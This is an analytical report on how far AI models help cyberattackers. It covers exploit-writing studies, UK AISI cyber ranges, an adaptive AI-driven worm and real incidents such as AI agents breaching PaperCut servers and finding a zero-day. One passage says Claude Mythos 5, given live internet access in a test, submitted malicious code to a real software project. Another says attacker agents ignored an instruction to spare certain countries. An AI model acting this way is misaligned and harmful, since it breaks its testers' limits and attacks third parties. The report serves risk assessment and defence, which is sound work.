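| Exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview's fastest crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mythos Preview's slowest exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |

The times are for the fastest successful attempt on each flaw. They show how long an attacker working on all the flaws at once would wait, not the model's total running time.

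Opus 4.8 came close on Windows. In several attempts it located the kernel and could read and write kernel memory, but it couldn't combine these primitives to take control. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the team gave three models 50 attempts each to crash Firefox through each of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

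Producing Windows crashes with Mythos Preview cost $2,200 in total, and producing Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit including failed attempts. Writing exploits was therefore still the more expensive step, even with the best model. Google has since reported turning patches into exploits with no human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

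These times are short compared with the patch gap. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Axios notes that IT teams often test patches before installing them, to avoid crashes, and that many patches require downtime. Even Firefox users who installed every update immediately were exposed for a time, because Mozilla's fixes appeared in its public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them.

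Xiao and colleagues note that their tests do not cover finding targets, delivering exploits, or avoiding detection. The Windows exploits work only for an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox exploits did not have to escape the browser's process sandbox.

The study's results are strong evidence that models make experts faster (throughput uplift), but they don't show how much a less skilled attacker could achieve. The study concludes that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, but no beginners took part, and experts had built the test environment and prepared the comparisons of the Windows versions. Mythos Preview also exploited fewer than half of the flaws.

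Xiao and colleagues also question Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of them. But a crash doesn't contradict a rating about exploitation. The model's full exploit for one flaw rated "unlikely" is better evidence, though it is a single case.

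### Drafting exploits from public records

An attacker may start with only a public description of a flaw, which reveals less than a patch. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Cisco, gave 17 models public records of known flaws, such as CVE descriptions and security advisories, and asked them to draft exploits without running anything. Of the 68 flaws tested, 46 let an attacker run code remotely, and 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

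GPT-5.2 compared each draft with a published exploit and scored it out of 26. For the 46 remote-code flaws, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 16.96. GPT-5.2 itself averaged 16.12, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 14.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 14.37.

Nobody ran the drafts to see if they worked, so the score of 16.96 out of 26 does not mean that 65% of them succeeded. Seven of the 26 points are for avoiding damage, guarding against misuse and documenting the code, which an attacker may not want. The ten points for targeting the right flaw and working reproducibly are more relevant to an attacker, and o3 earned 6.3 of them, but these too are based on a judge's opinion of how the code looks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can be biased and inconsistent, and recommend that future studies rely mainly on running the exploits.

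In the study, models scored substantially higher when they got the US government's database entry as well as the CVE description and number, but further records added little. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, on more than 4,500 flaws and their exploits. Its score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on remote-code flaws but fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on path traversal, so the training didn't make it better at writing exploits in general.

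### How long attackers take

As a historical baseline, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis and say that 16 of its 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. The analysis, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), seems to show the reverse. It covers 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. For 25 of them (42%), the first known attack came after the patch. It came within a week of the patch for 12% and later in the first month for another 15%. These must be percentages of all 60 flaws, since no whole number of flaws is 15% of 25. About 16 of the 25 n-days therefore took less than a month to exploit, and about nine took longer.

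This makes the baseline faster than Anthropic suggests, though still much slower than Mythos Preview. Later data are similar. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found 41 n-days among the flaws disclosed in 2023, and that attackers were most likely to start exploiting an n-day within a month of the patch. *State of exploit development*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, covers 11,079 published exploits instead of attacks. Of these, 14% appeared before the patch, 23% within a week after it and 50% within a month.

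All these figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, and the attack dates also reflect the time attackers spent on delivery and other work. RAND's median of 22 days is a better comparison for exploit writing alone.

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, and 32 days for 2021–22. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports an estimated mean of minus seven days.

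The mean time from patch to exploit is now minus one week, which is possible only because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. A few zero-days that attackers used for a long time can outweigh many n-days, so the 70-day fall in the mean since 2018 doesn't show that attackers now turn patches into exploits 70 days faster. The table shows three invented sets of ten flaws, each with eight n-days and two zero-days.

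| First attack on each of the eight n-days | First attack on each of the two zero-days | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day after the patch | 39 days before | −7 days | 1 day |
| 10 days after | 75 days before | −7 days | 10 days |
| 20 days after | 115 days before | −7 days | 20 days |

In the second row, for example, the mean is (8 × 10 − 2 × 75)/10 = −7. All three rows have this mean, although attackers exploit patched flaws twenty times as fast in the first row as in the third. The mean would fall further if investigators found that attackers began using one of the zero-days earlier than previously thought, even if attackers exploited patched flaws no faster.

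Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, as shown by the share of zero-days, which was 58% in Metrick and colleagues' sample and 70% among the 2023 flaws. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) uses the mean of minus seven days to argue that attackers often exploit flaws a week before the patch. The mean doesn't show this, because in the table no flaw was first attacked a week before its patch, and most were first attacked after it.

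The earlier averages were positive even though most of the flaws were zero-days, so some n-days must have had very long delays. Metrick and colleagues mention flaws from 2010 and 2012 whose first known attacks came in 2019. In a sample of 60 flaws, one nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the mean, so having fewer such cases could partly explain the fall from 63 days.

Time-to-exploit also records only the first attack on each flaw, so it leaves out how long later attackers took, which someone assessing the n-day route needs to know. North Korean hackers were exploiting a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player by September 2017, before it was public, so its time-to-exploit is negative. A Russian group was using the same flaw within eight days of its disclosure, and criminals were using it within about a month. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports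 a similar pattern for a SharePoint flaw in 2025, which at least two groups exploited as a zero-day and three more exploited after the patch.

Once someone publishes an exploit or proof of concept for a flaw, other attackers may not need a model. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws for which the first signs of exploitation came within two days of publication. A model helps most before an exploit or proof of concept is public, while each attacker still has to develop an exploit from the patch.

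### When each route pays

An n-day exploit saves the attacker the search for a flaw, but it works on fewer systems as owners install the patch. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances are often slow or difficult to patch, so n-days stay useful against them for longer. An attacker can search for a zero-day in whatever software a target uses, instead of waiting for a suitable patch.

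For an attacker who doesn't care which victims they get, the earlier formula C = F/N + c shows when each route is cheaper. Suppose a fraction u of M possible victims have not installed the patch, and the attacker can cheaply check which ones. An n-day then reaches uM victims and a zero-day reaches all M. If the cost c of attacking each victim is the same, the n-day is cheaper per victim as long as

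u > Fₙ / F_z

where Fₙ is the one-off cost of the n-day exploit and F_z that of finding and exploiting a zero-day. The table uses invented figures and assumes that writing either exploit costs $2,000.

| Cost of finding a new flaw | Total cost of the zero-day | The n-day is cheaper per victim while more than this share is unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
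| $200 | $2,200 | 91% |

As discovery gets cheaper, the n-day loses its advantage over the zero-day sooner after the patch, and the number of reachable victims matters more. If attacking each victim costs $500, saving a few dollars per victim on the exploit matters less than reaching ten times as many victims. This supports the forecast by Google executive deSouza, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), that cheaper zero-days will lead to mass exploitation and ransomware attacks by groups that once used them sparingly.

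The formula doesn't apply when an attacker has chosen a single target. An n-day won't work if that target has installed the patch, and the attacker usually doesn't need a zero-day if it hasn't.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has put more emphasis on n-days, suggesting in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that attackers may find it "more accessible or efficient" to exploit n-days with AI than to discover zero-days (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). By the group's count, attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and the monthly average for zero-days rose from 8 to 11 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Subtracting the zero-days from the monthly average for all exploited flaws leaves roughly 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026.

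Exploited n-days therefore became about two and a half times as common, while exploited zero-days rose by just over a third. This fits the suggestion, but zero-days still made up about 88 of the 141 exploited flaws. We also can't tell from these counts whether attackers used AI. Attackers had many more n-days to choose from, because developers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August, up from 5,045 in January.

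The cost of finding flaws has also changed quickly. Mythos Preview's Windows n-day exploits cost about $2,000 each in June. OpenAI's later search of the Linux kernel cost $1,280 to $1,900 for each new flaw and its exploit, though it used a newer model and had the source code. Still, finding a new flaw may no longer add much to the cost of an attack if the flaw only needs to help someone already on the machine. It may add far more for flaws that let an attacker in from outside, which the search of OpenBSD failed to find.

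For now, Google's suggestion is most plausible for criminals who will attack any unpatched system, and least plausible for spies who want to break into a particular, well-maintained one. Easier discovery can also help attackers who only use n-days, because defenders use models to find flaws too, and attackers can study every patch the defenders publish. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which its finders disclosed in February 2026. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of the disclosure, and five more within seven.

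## Measuring delivery and the compromise of hosts

Someone who tests an exploit in a laboratory chooses the software version, knows the settings and can restart the target after a crash. An attacker has none of these advantages on a victim's machine. Even if the exploit works there, it may give the attacker control of only one program on one computer, without access to the data they want.

### How many machines an exploit can reach

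An exploit works against a machine only if the attacker can reach the vulnerable program, the machine runs an affected version with the vulnerable function switched on, and no firewall or security software blocks the attack or alerts someone who stops it in time. The attacker can reach the program either directly over the network or through a file or web page that someone opens.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 organisations use a program with a newly found flaw. If 30% of them let outsiders reach the program, half of those run an affected version, and 40% of those running an affected version have the vulnerable function switched on, there are 600 possible victims. If security software stops the exploit at half of these, N in the earlier formula C = F/N + c is 300. An exploit that cost $30,000 to develop then adds $100 to the cost of each victim, instead of the $3 it would add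 if all 10,000 organisations were compromised. A language model can raise N by adapting the exploit to more versions and settings, which is tedious work for a person.

Some attackers avoid these conditions by not using an exploit. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

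### Six requests to a file server

Mythos Preview's exploit for the FreeBSD file server shows how delivery limits shape an exploit. The flaw, since patched, was a simple overflow, but the model had to solve two further problems to use it.

The server rejected any request that did not carry the identifier of an open session. An attacker could open a session without a password, but to work out its identifier they needed certain facts about the machine, including when it had started. Without those facts, they might have to try all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. At a thousand guesses a second, that would take up to 50 days, and an administrator might well notice the flood of rejected requests. Mythos Preview found that a server also running a newer version of the file-sharing protocol would give any caller enough information to find the identifier in a few guesses. The time the exploit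 takes could therefore range from moments to weeks, depending on the server's settings.

The other problem was that the exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes, but a single request had room for only 200. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview split it into six requests. The first five placed pieces of data in the server's memory, and the sixth used them. Each of the first five had to leave the server running, because a crash would have erased the pieces already in place.

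The exploit ended by adding the attacker's key to those the server accepts for administrator logins, so the attacker could return without using the flaw again. It therefore also completed part of the host-compromise stage. An independent company had also exploited this flaw with the older Opus 4.6, but that model needed human guidance, while Mythos Preview needed no help after the initial request.

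However, the model did not have to find a victim. In *Claude Code cracks FreeBSD within four hours*, a thread on the FreeBSD forum, one user pointed out that the newer protocol is off by default and that nobody should expose such a file server to the internet. This is only a forum comment, but "anyone on the internet" can indeed take over only servers reachable from it. The test also doesn't show whether security software would have detected six such strange requests.

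### Single skills

The FreeBSD exploit gave full control of the machine because the vulnerable code was part of the kernel. Many exploits give the attacker only an ordinary user's permissions, so most of the host-compromise stage remains. Attackers often move to other machines using passwords found on those they already control.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the skills needed for delivery and compromise, first separately and then in sequence. The separate tests are capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 95 of these challenges, on topics such as working out what a compiled program does, exploiting memory flaws, breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

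No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

AISI also compares models by how long the tasks they complete take people. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then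 did much better than that trend predicted.

But these tasks had become too easy to measure how much better the models were. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

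A model that is good at each skill can still fail to combine them, for example if it loses track of a password it found hours earlier. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. In "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps and spans four sections of a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to explore the network, find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

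"Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The table shows the results on both ranges, with a dash where AISI's posts and The Decoder's article give no figure.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
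| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | About 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | – | – |

These scores are rough because each is based on ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would still appear about a quarter of the time. The later version's three completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence that it had improved. GPT-5.5's rise from two completions to three could easily be due to chance.

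In their early failures on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the control system. They hardly got to try attacking the industrial equipment, so these failures are not evidence that models are bad at it.

Both ranges start after the attacker has got into the network, so they measure host compromise and what follows it but provide almost no evidence about delivery from outside.

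### Average steps and full completions

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, and possibly none of the ten ended near step 22.

The average number of steps completed is useful for comparing models that rarely finish, because it counts partial progress. If only completed runs counted, a model that always stopped at step 31 would score the same as one that always stopped at step 2. But the average can understate how much more useful one model is to an attacker than another. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never reached the database, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and reached it in almost a third of its attempts.

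A small gain in the reliability of each step can also make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If every step succeeds with probability q and any failure ends the run, the chance of completing all 32 steps is q³². Raising q from about 96.3% to about 98.4% therefore doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

The real steps are not equally hard. If every step had a q of 96.3%, a model would complete about 18 on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22, so its hardest steps probably came late in the attack. A spy who needs that database has still failed if the attack stops at step 25, but a thief may already have found files worth stealing on another machine.

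### The token budget

These scores also depend on how long AISI let the models work. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. The best models were still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects they would have gone further with a higher one.

AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task for its task-length estimates. This low limit makes it easier to compare models over time, but it understates what the newest models can do, because they benefit most from more tokens. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length for them.

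An attacker would choose the token budget for each attempt based on its results. If attempts use 100 million tokens each and 30% succeed, each success takes about 333 million tokens on average. Doubling the budget would use the same number of tokens per success if it raised the success rate to 60%. The attacker would probably still prefer the longer attempts, because each failure on a real network may leave traces. The company may also change its passwords before the next attempt, whereas AISI could try each range ten times, each time on a fresh copy.

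### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contained a route that its designers had planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the new range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

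The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), except for the number of GPT-6 Astra's runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
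| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As with the $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. But the difference between the fastest run and a typical one matters much less here, because every run succeeded. An attacker could expect to pay about $168 and wait less than a day.

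That is much cheaper than human work. The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours, which would cost about $5,000 at the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for a Google security expert, and Zero Energy is a harder network. Such savings reduce c in the cost formula, which matters most to attackers with many targets.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are also much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

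Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start, which makes it harder to say how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against a real network with the same protections. The error casts less doubt on the progress since GPT-5.6 Sol if that model had the same head start and still failed every time. OpenAI's safeguards were also switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the model.

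### A worm that adapts to each machine

WannaCry spread by itself, but it could use only the exploit its makers had given it, which a single patch blocked. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a language model could instead choose a new attack for each machine it reached. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor, so no company could have blocked requests to the model or cut off access to it.

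The researchers ran the experiment on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated internet-connected appliances. They gave each machine at least one known flaw or common security mistake. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, always starting from one machine that the worm already controlled.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of its 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training.

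Because the worm runs its model on compromised computers, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, according to Guan and colleagues. That would reduce c in the cost formula to zero. But the worm has to find machines with a powerful enough graphics processor, since infected machines without one must send their requests to a machine that has one. An administrator might also notice that the processor had been in heavy use for days.

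The worm was also slow, reaching about three machines a day, far fewer than WannaCry. The comparison is a bit unfair because a network of 33 machines leaves little room for growth, but working out a separate attack on each machine does take time. The advantage for the worm's makers would be that patching one flaw no longer stops it.

Single attempts often failed, and the worm succeeded largely because its copies kept returning to difficult machines until an attack worked. They could keep trying because the network had no active defence to respond to failed attacks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. They also left out features that would help the worm hide, so the study can't show how it would perform against defenders looking for it.

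### Tests with someone watching

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Zero Energy had better protections, but it also had no security team monitoring it.

This omission could change the results substantially. Suppose each conspicuous action, such as trying a stolen password on many machines, has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. An attacker who takes 20 such actions goes undetected 67% of the time, but one who takes 100 does so only 13% of the time. Two models with the same score on today's ranges could differ this much, because the score doesn't depend on how many conspicuous actions they take. The models might also take fewer of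 them if detection could end the attack, so their behaviour on a range without defenders is a poor guide to how well they can hide.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker has finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would fit into a single night, so at a company whose security staff work office hours, the attack might be over before anyone read the alert. A company with staff on duty around the clock would have a much better chance of responding in time, particularly during a run of 15 hours.

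Some tests measure evasion as a separate skill. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that other researchers had neglected evasion and persistence, and they included evasion in their 2025 challenges. Irregular has a set of 22 short challenges in network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Even if it solved every evasion challenge, that would not show it could stay hidden throughout an intrusion, which is harder than hiding one action.

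Irregular also tests whole attacks, in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from its own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of these on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, covers seven stages, from reconnaissance and initial access to control of the whole network, and concludes that a leading model can complete all of them by itself against a real network. It is one of the few assessments to include getting in from outside, which AISI's first two ranges skip. But Booz Allen uses the result to argue that the United States should speed up its own work on AI attacks, and a success against one network does not show how often the model would succeed against others.

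Realistic defences are hard to build into a test. Many companies use endpoint detection and response, software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour and can block it. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes a practice network that includes a commercial product of this kind, but it was used to test AI agents that configure the defence, not agents that attack. The paper notes that these products now contain AI components that make their own decisions, and that outsiders can't inspect how they do so. A model that evades one product might therefore fail against another, or against the same one after an update. AISI plans to add active monitoring, endpoint detection and live responses to its ranges.

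Testers can also make an evaluation more realistic by giving the model live internet access, as an attacker would have, but in an AISI test in July 2026 this led Claude Mythos 5 to submit malicious code to a real software project. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming most of them, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

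## Checking test results against real attacks

Tests show what a model can do when someone gives it a target. To learn whether this ability helps attackers, we need records of real attacks, which are much less complete. Investigators work from the traces an attacker left, so they miss most of the attacker's failures and seldom learn how long the attacker took to find the flaw.

### How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

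A victim's computer may record the exploit it received, but not who or what wrote it. The style of the code is one clue, because language models tend to add long explanations and tidy help menus. This is fairly weak evidence. It suggests that a model wrote the file, but a person may still have found the flaw, and the exploit may not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers sort through exploits that people publish online. Fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a flaw attracts attention, and many of the AI-written pages contain no exploit code.

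AI companies can also see what their own users ask for. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Prompt logs show what an attacker wanted to do, but not whether the attack worked on a victim. They also don't cover attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

The best evidence comes from the attackers' own servers. In two of the cases below, the attackers left a server open to the internet, so investigators could look through their tools or read their prompts. The best-documented attackers are therefore careless ones, and a spy agency that ran the same software behind a password might never appear in a report.

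The known cases may also be biased in the other direction, with clumsy AI attacks over-represented relative to careful ones. According to Riley, Google found that AI agents allowed to run freely leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect.

Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products, and frightening cases are good publicity for them. Reassuring figures can also be good for business. VulnCheck, which reports that attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, sells data on which ones they exploit. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to look at what each company observed before accepting its description. Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) provides a partial check. The foundation now scans the internet every day for exposed copies of 15 AI attack frameworks, but it can't see copies that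 their owners have hidden, and an exposed copy may belong to someone only testing their own network.

### May: a way past two-factor authentication

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. It was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Criminals were planning to use it on many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

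The script had many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, detailed help menus, and a layout that resembled a textbook example. It also gave the flaw a severity score that the model had made up. No official score could have existed because the software's developers didn't know about the flaw, and a criminal has little use for one. Based on these signs, Google had "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

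The signs are much better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw. Someone who found the flaw by hand could have asked a chatbot to write the script, which would then show the same signs. The type of flaw supports Google's view a little. A developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule about the second check. Fuzzers would miss this because nothing crashes, but a model or a person reading the code can notice the contradiction.

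The exploit also required a valid username and password, which the criminals would have had to steal, guess or buy for every victim. In the earlier cost formula, a model may have lowered the one-off cost F, but a good part of the cost per target c remained.

### August: PaperCut

PaperCut makes software that manages printing in schools and offices. Kovacs (2026) reports in *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* that attackers were already exploiting the software when the company issued an emergency patch in late August. They combined two flaws, both zero-days at the time.

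The campaign that became known for its AI agents came later. The security company GreyNoise tracked it four days after disclosure, when the flaws were already n-days. Neither Riley nor Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, mentions any sign of AI in the earlier zero-day attacks. The case therefore provides evidence about exploit writing and the stages after it, but almost none about discovery.

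The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, developed the exploit in a lab with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex tool with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker was running code on a real victim's server in under four hours. The developers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, but they had no patch to study. Security researchers who used language models also had working PaperCut exploits within a day of disclosure.

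An ordinary internet-scanning service supplied the list of targets. The agents then broke into at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The table shows how far they got. A domain administrator can control the Windows machines and accounts across an organisation's network.

| What the attacker obtained | Victims | Share of the 395 organisations |
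|---|---|---|
| Access to a PaperCut server | 395 | 100% |
| Usernames and passwords | 280 | 71% |
| Secrets from the operating system or domain | 147 | 37% |
| Domain administrator rights | 12 | 3% |

The agents rarely became domain administrator, but when they did, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes. At a high school in the United States, it took 7 minutes. So these stages of an attack can go very fast.

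The 3% does not measure success in the same way as the cyber-range tests, where GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve runs. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data or just to collect access for others to use. If the goal was to collect access, the agents may not have needed to go further at most victims. The agents also used a different model, and they probably spent far less time on each network than the 15-hour median in AISI's test.

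The agents did fail to follow an instruction their operator cared about, which was to leave 28 countries alone, mainly former Soviet states. GreyNoise found victims in Russia and Kazakhstan, as well as China and Pakistan. This could be a problem for a criminal who wants to avoid trouble with the local police. It is an example of the thermostatic effect the Golden Gate Institute describes, in which more attacks provoke a stronger response.

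More than half of the victims (204) were in education. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base rather than an interest in schools. The attacker targeted whichever organisations ran the software and had left it reachable, which is how N works in the cost formula for an unselective criminal.

### November: exploit_agent

In September, Google wrote that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, but two months later it had found one. Riley describes the framework, called exploit_agent, which Google discovered on an exposed server. It was connected to several language models, some from leading companies and some running locally. The framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

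A model therefore did everything from identifying the flaw to launching the exploit, but only for flaws that developers had already found. This fits Google's view that attackers with models may work more efficiently by targeting n-days. A patch limits the code the model has to examine, while a search for new flaws has no such limit.

The server also held data from victims, and Google's information suggests that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But it also contained password-guessing scripts, so some of the data may have come from break-ins without an exploit. Riley doesn't give the number of victims or the share of patches that became working exploits. Without that share, we can't compare exploit_agent's success rate with that of Mythos Preview, which exploited fewer than half of the flaws in Anthropic's tests.

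### November: Cairn and MONAI Label

The strongest evidence that AI agents have discovered a zero-day during a real attack comes from Amazon. On 10 September, its investigators found an open server running Cairn, free software that coordinates several AI agents working towards a goal. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the investigators could view the platform's history, including the operator's prompts, which were in Simplified Chinese. The operator had supplied the internet addresses of universities in East Asia and asked for shell access (the ability to run commands on a machine), and the agents chose the steps themselves.

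The agents failed for a long time. In one attempt, they took 148 actions over 16 hours, including an attack with Log4Shell, a well-known older flaw. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents then collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as faculty directories and research papers. They spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on various university systems, and none worked.

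The agents finally got in through MONAI Label, an open-source AI application for medical images. They went from exploring the program to exploiting a flaw in it in about 11 minutes, and gained full control of the server in a later session. Amazon calls the flaw a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. Someone else may still have known about the flaw privately, but the agents are unlikely to have simply looked it up.

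The 11-minute figure, like the $50 cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, makes sense only in hindsight, because the operator waited most of a day for a way in. The time taken by the whole search is a fairer measure for comparing attackers with and without a model. Even so, a day in which the agents do nearly all the work is very little time for a zero-day, compared with the weeks or months that Ablon and Bogart's sources spent on a search.

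But the agents had an easier task than a team that must find a flaw in one particular, well-tested product, because they could attack any program they could reach on the university's servers. If each of k programs has probability p of containing a flaw the agents can find, the chance that at least one does is 1 – (1 – p)ᵏ. With invented figures of 20 programs and 5% for each, that chance is 64%. An organisation that runs a lot of little-known software may therefore be much easier to break into with a zero-day than results for Firefox or OpenBSD suggest.

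The agents were also unusually quick to use the zero-day, as attackers would be if they no longer had to save their zero-days. The NSA at first had a senior supervisor approve every target of its EternalBlue exploit. In this attack, the agents turned to a new flaw after guessing passwords hadn't worked, and the attacker apparently used it again on a second university straight away.

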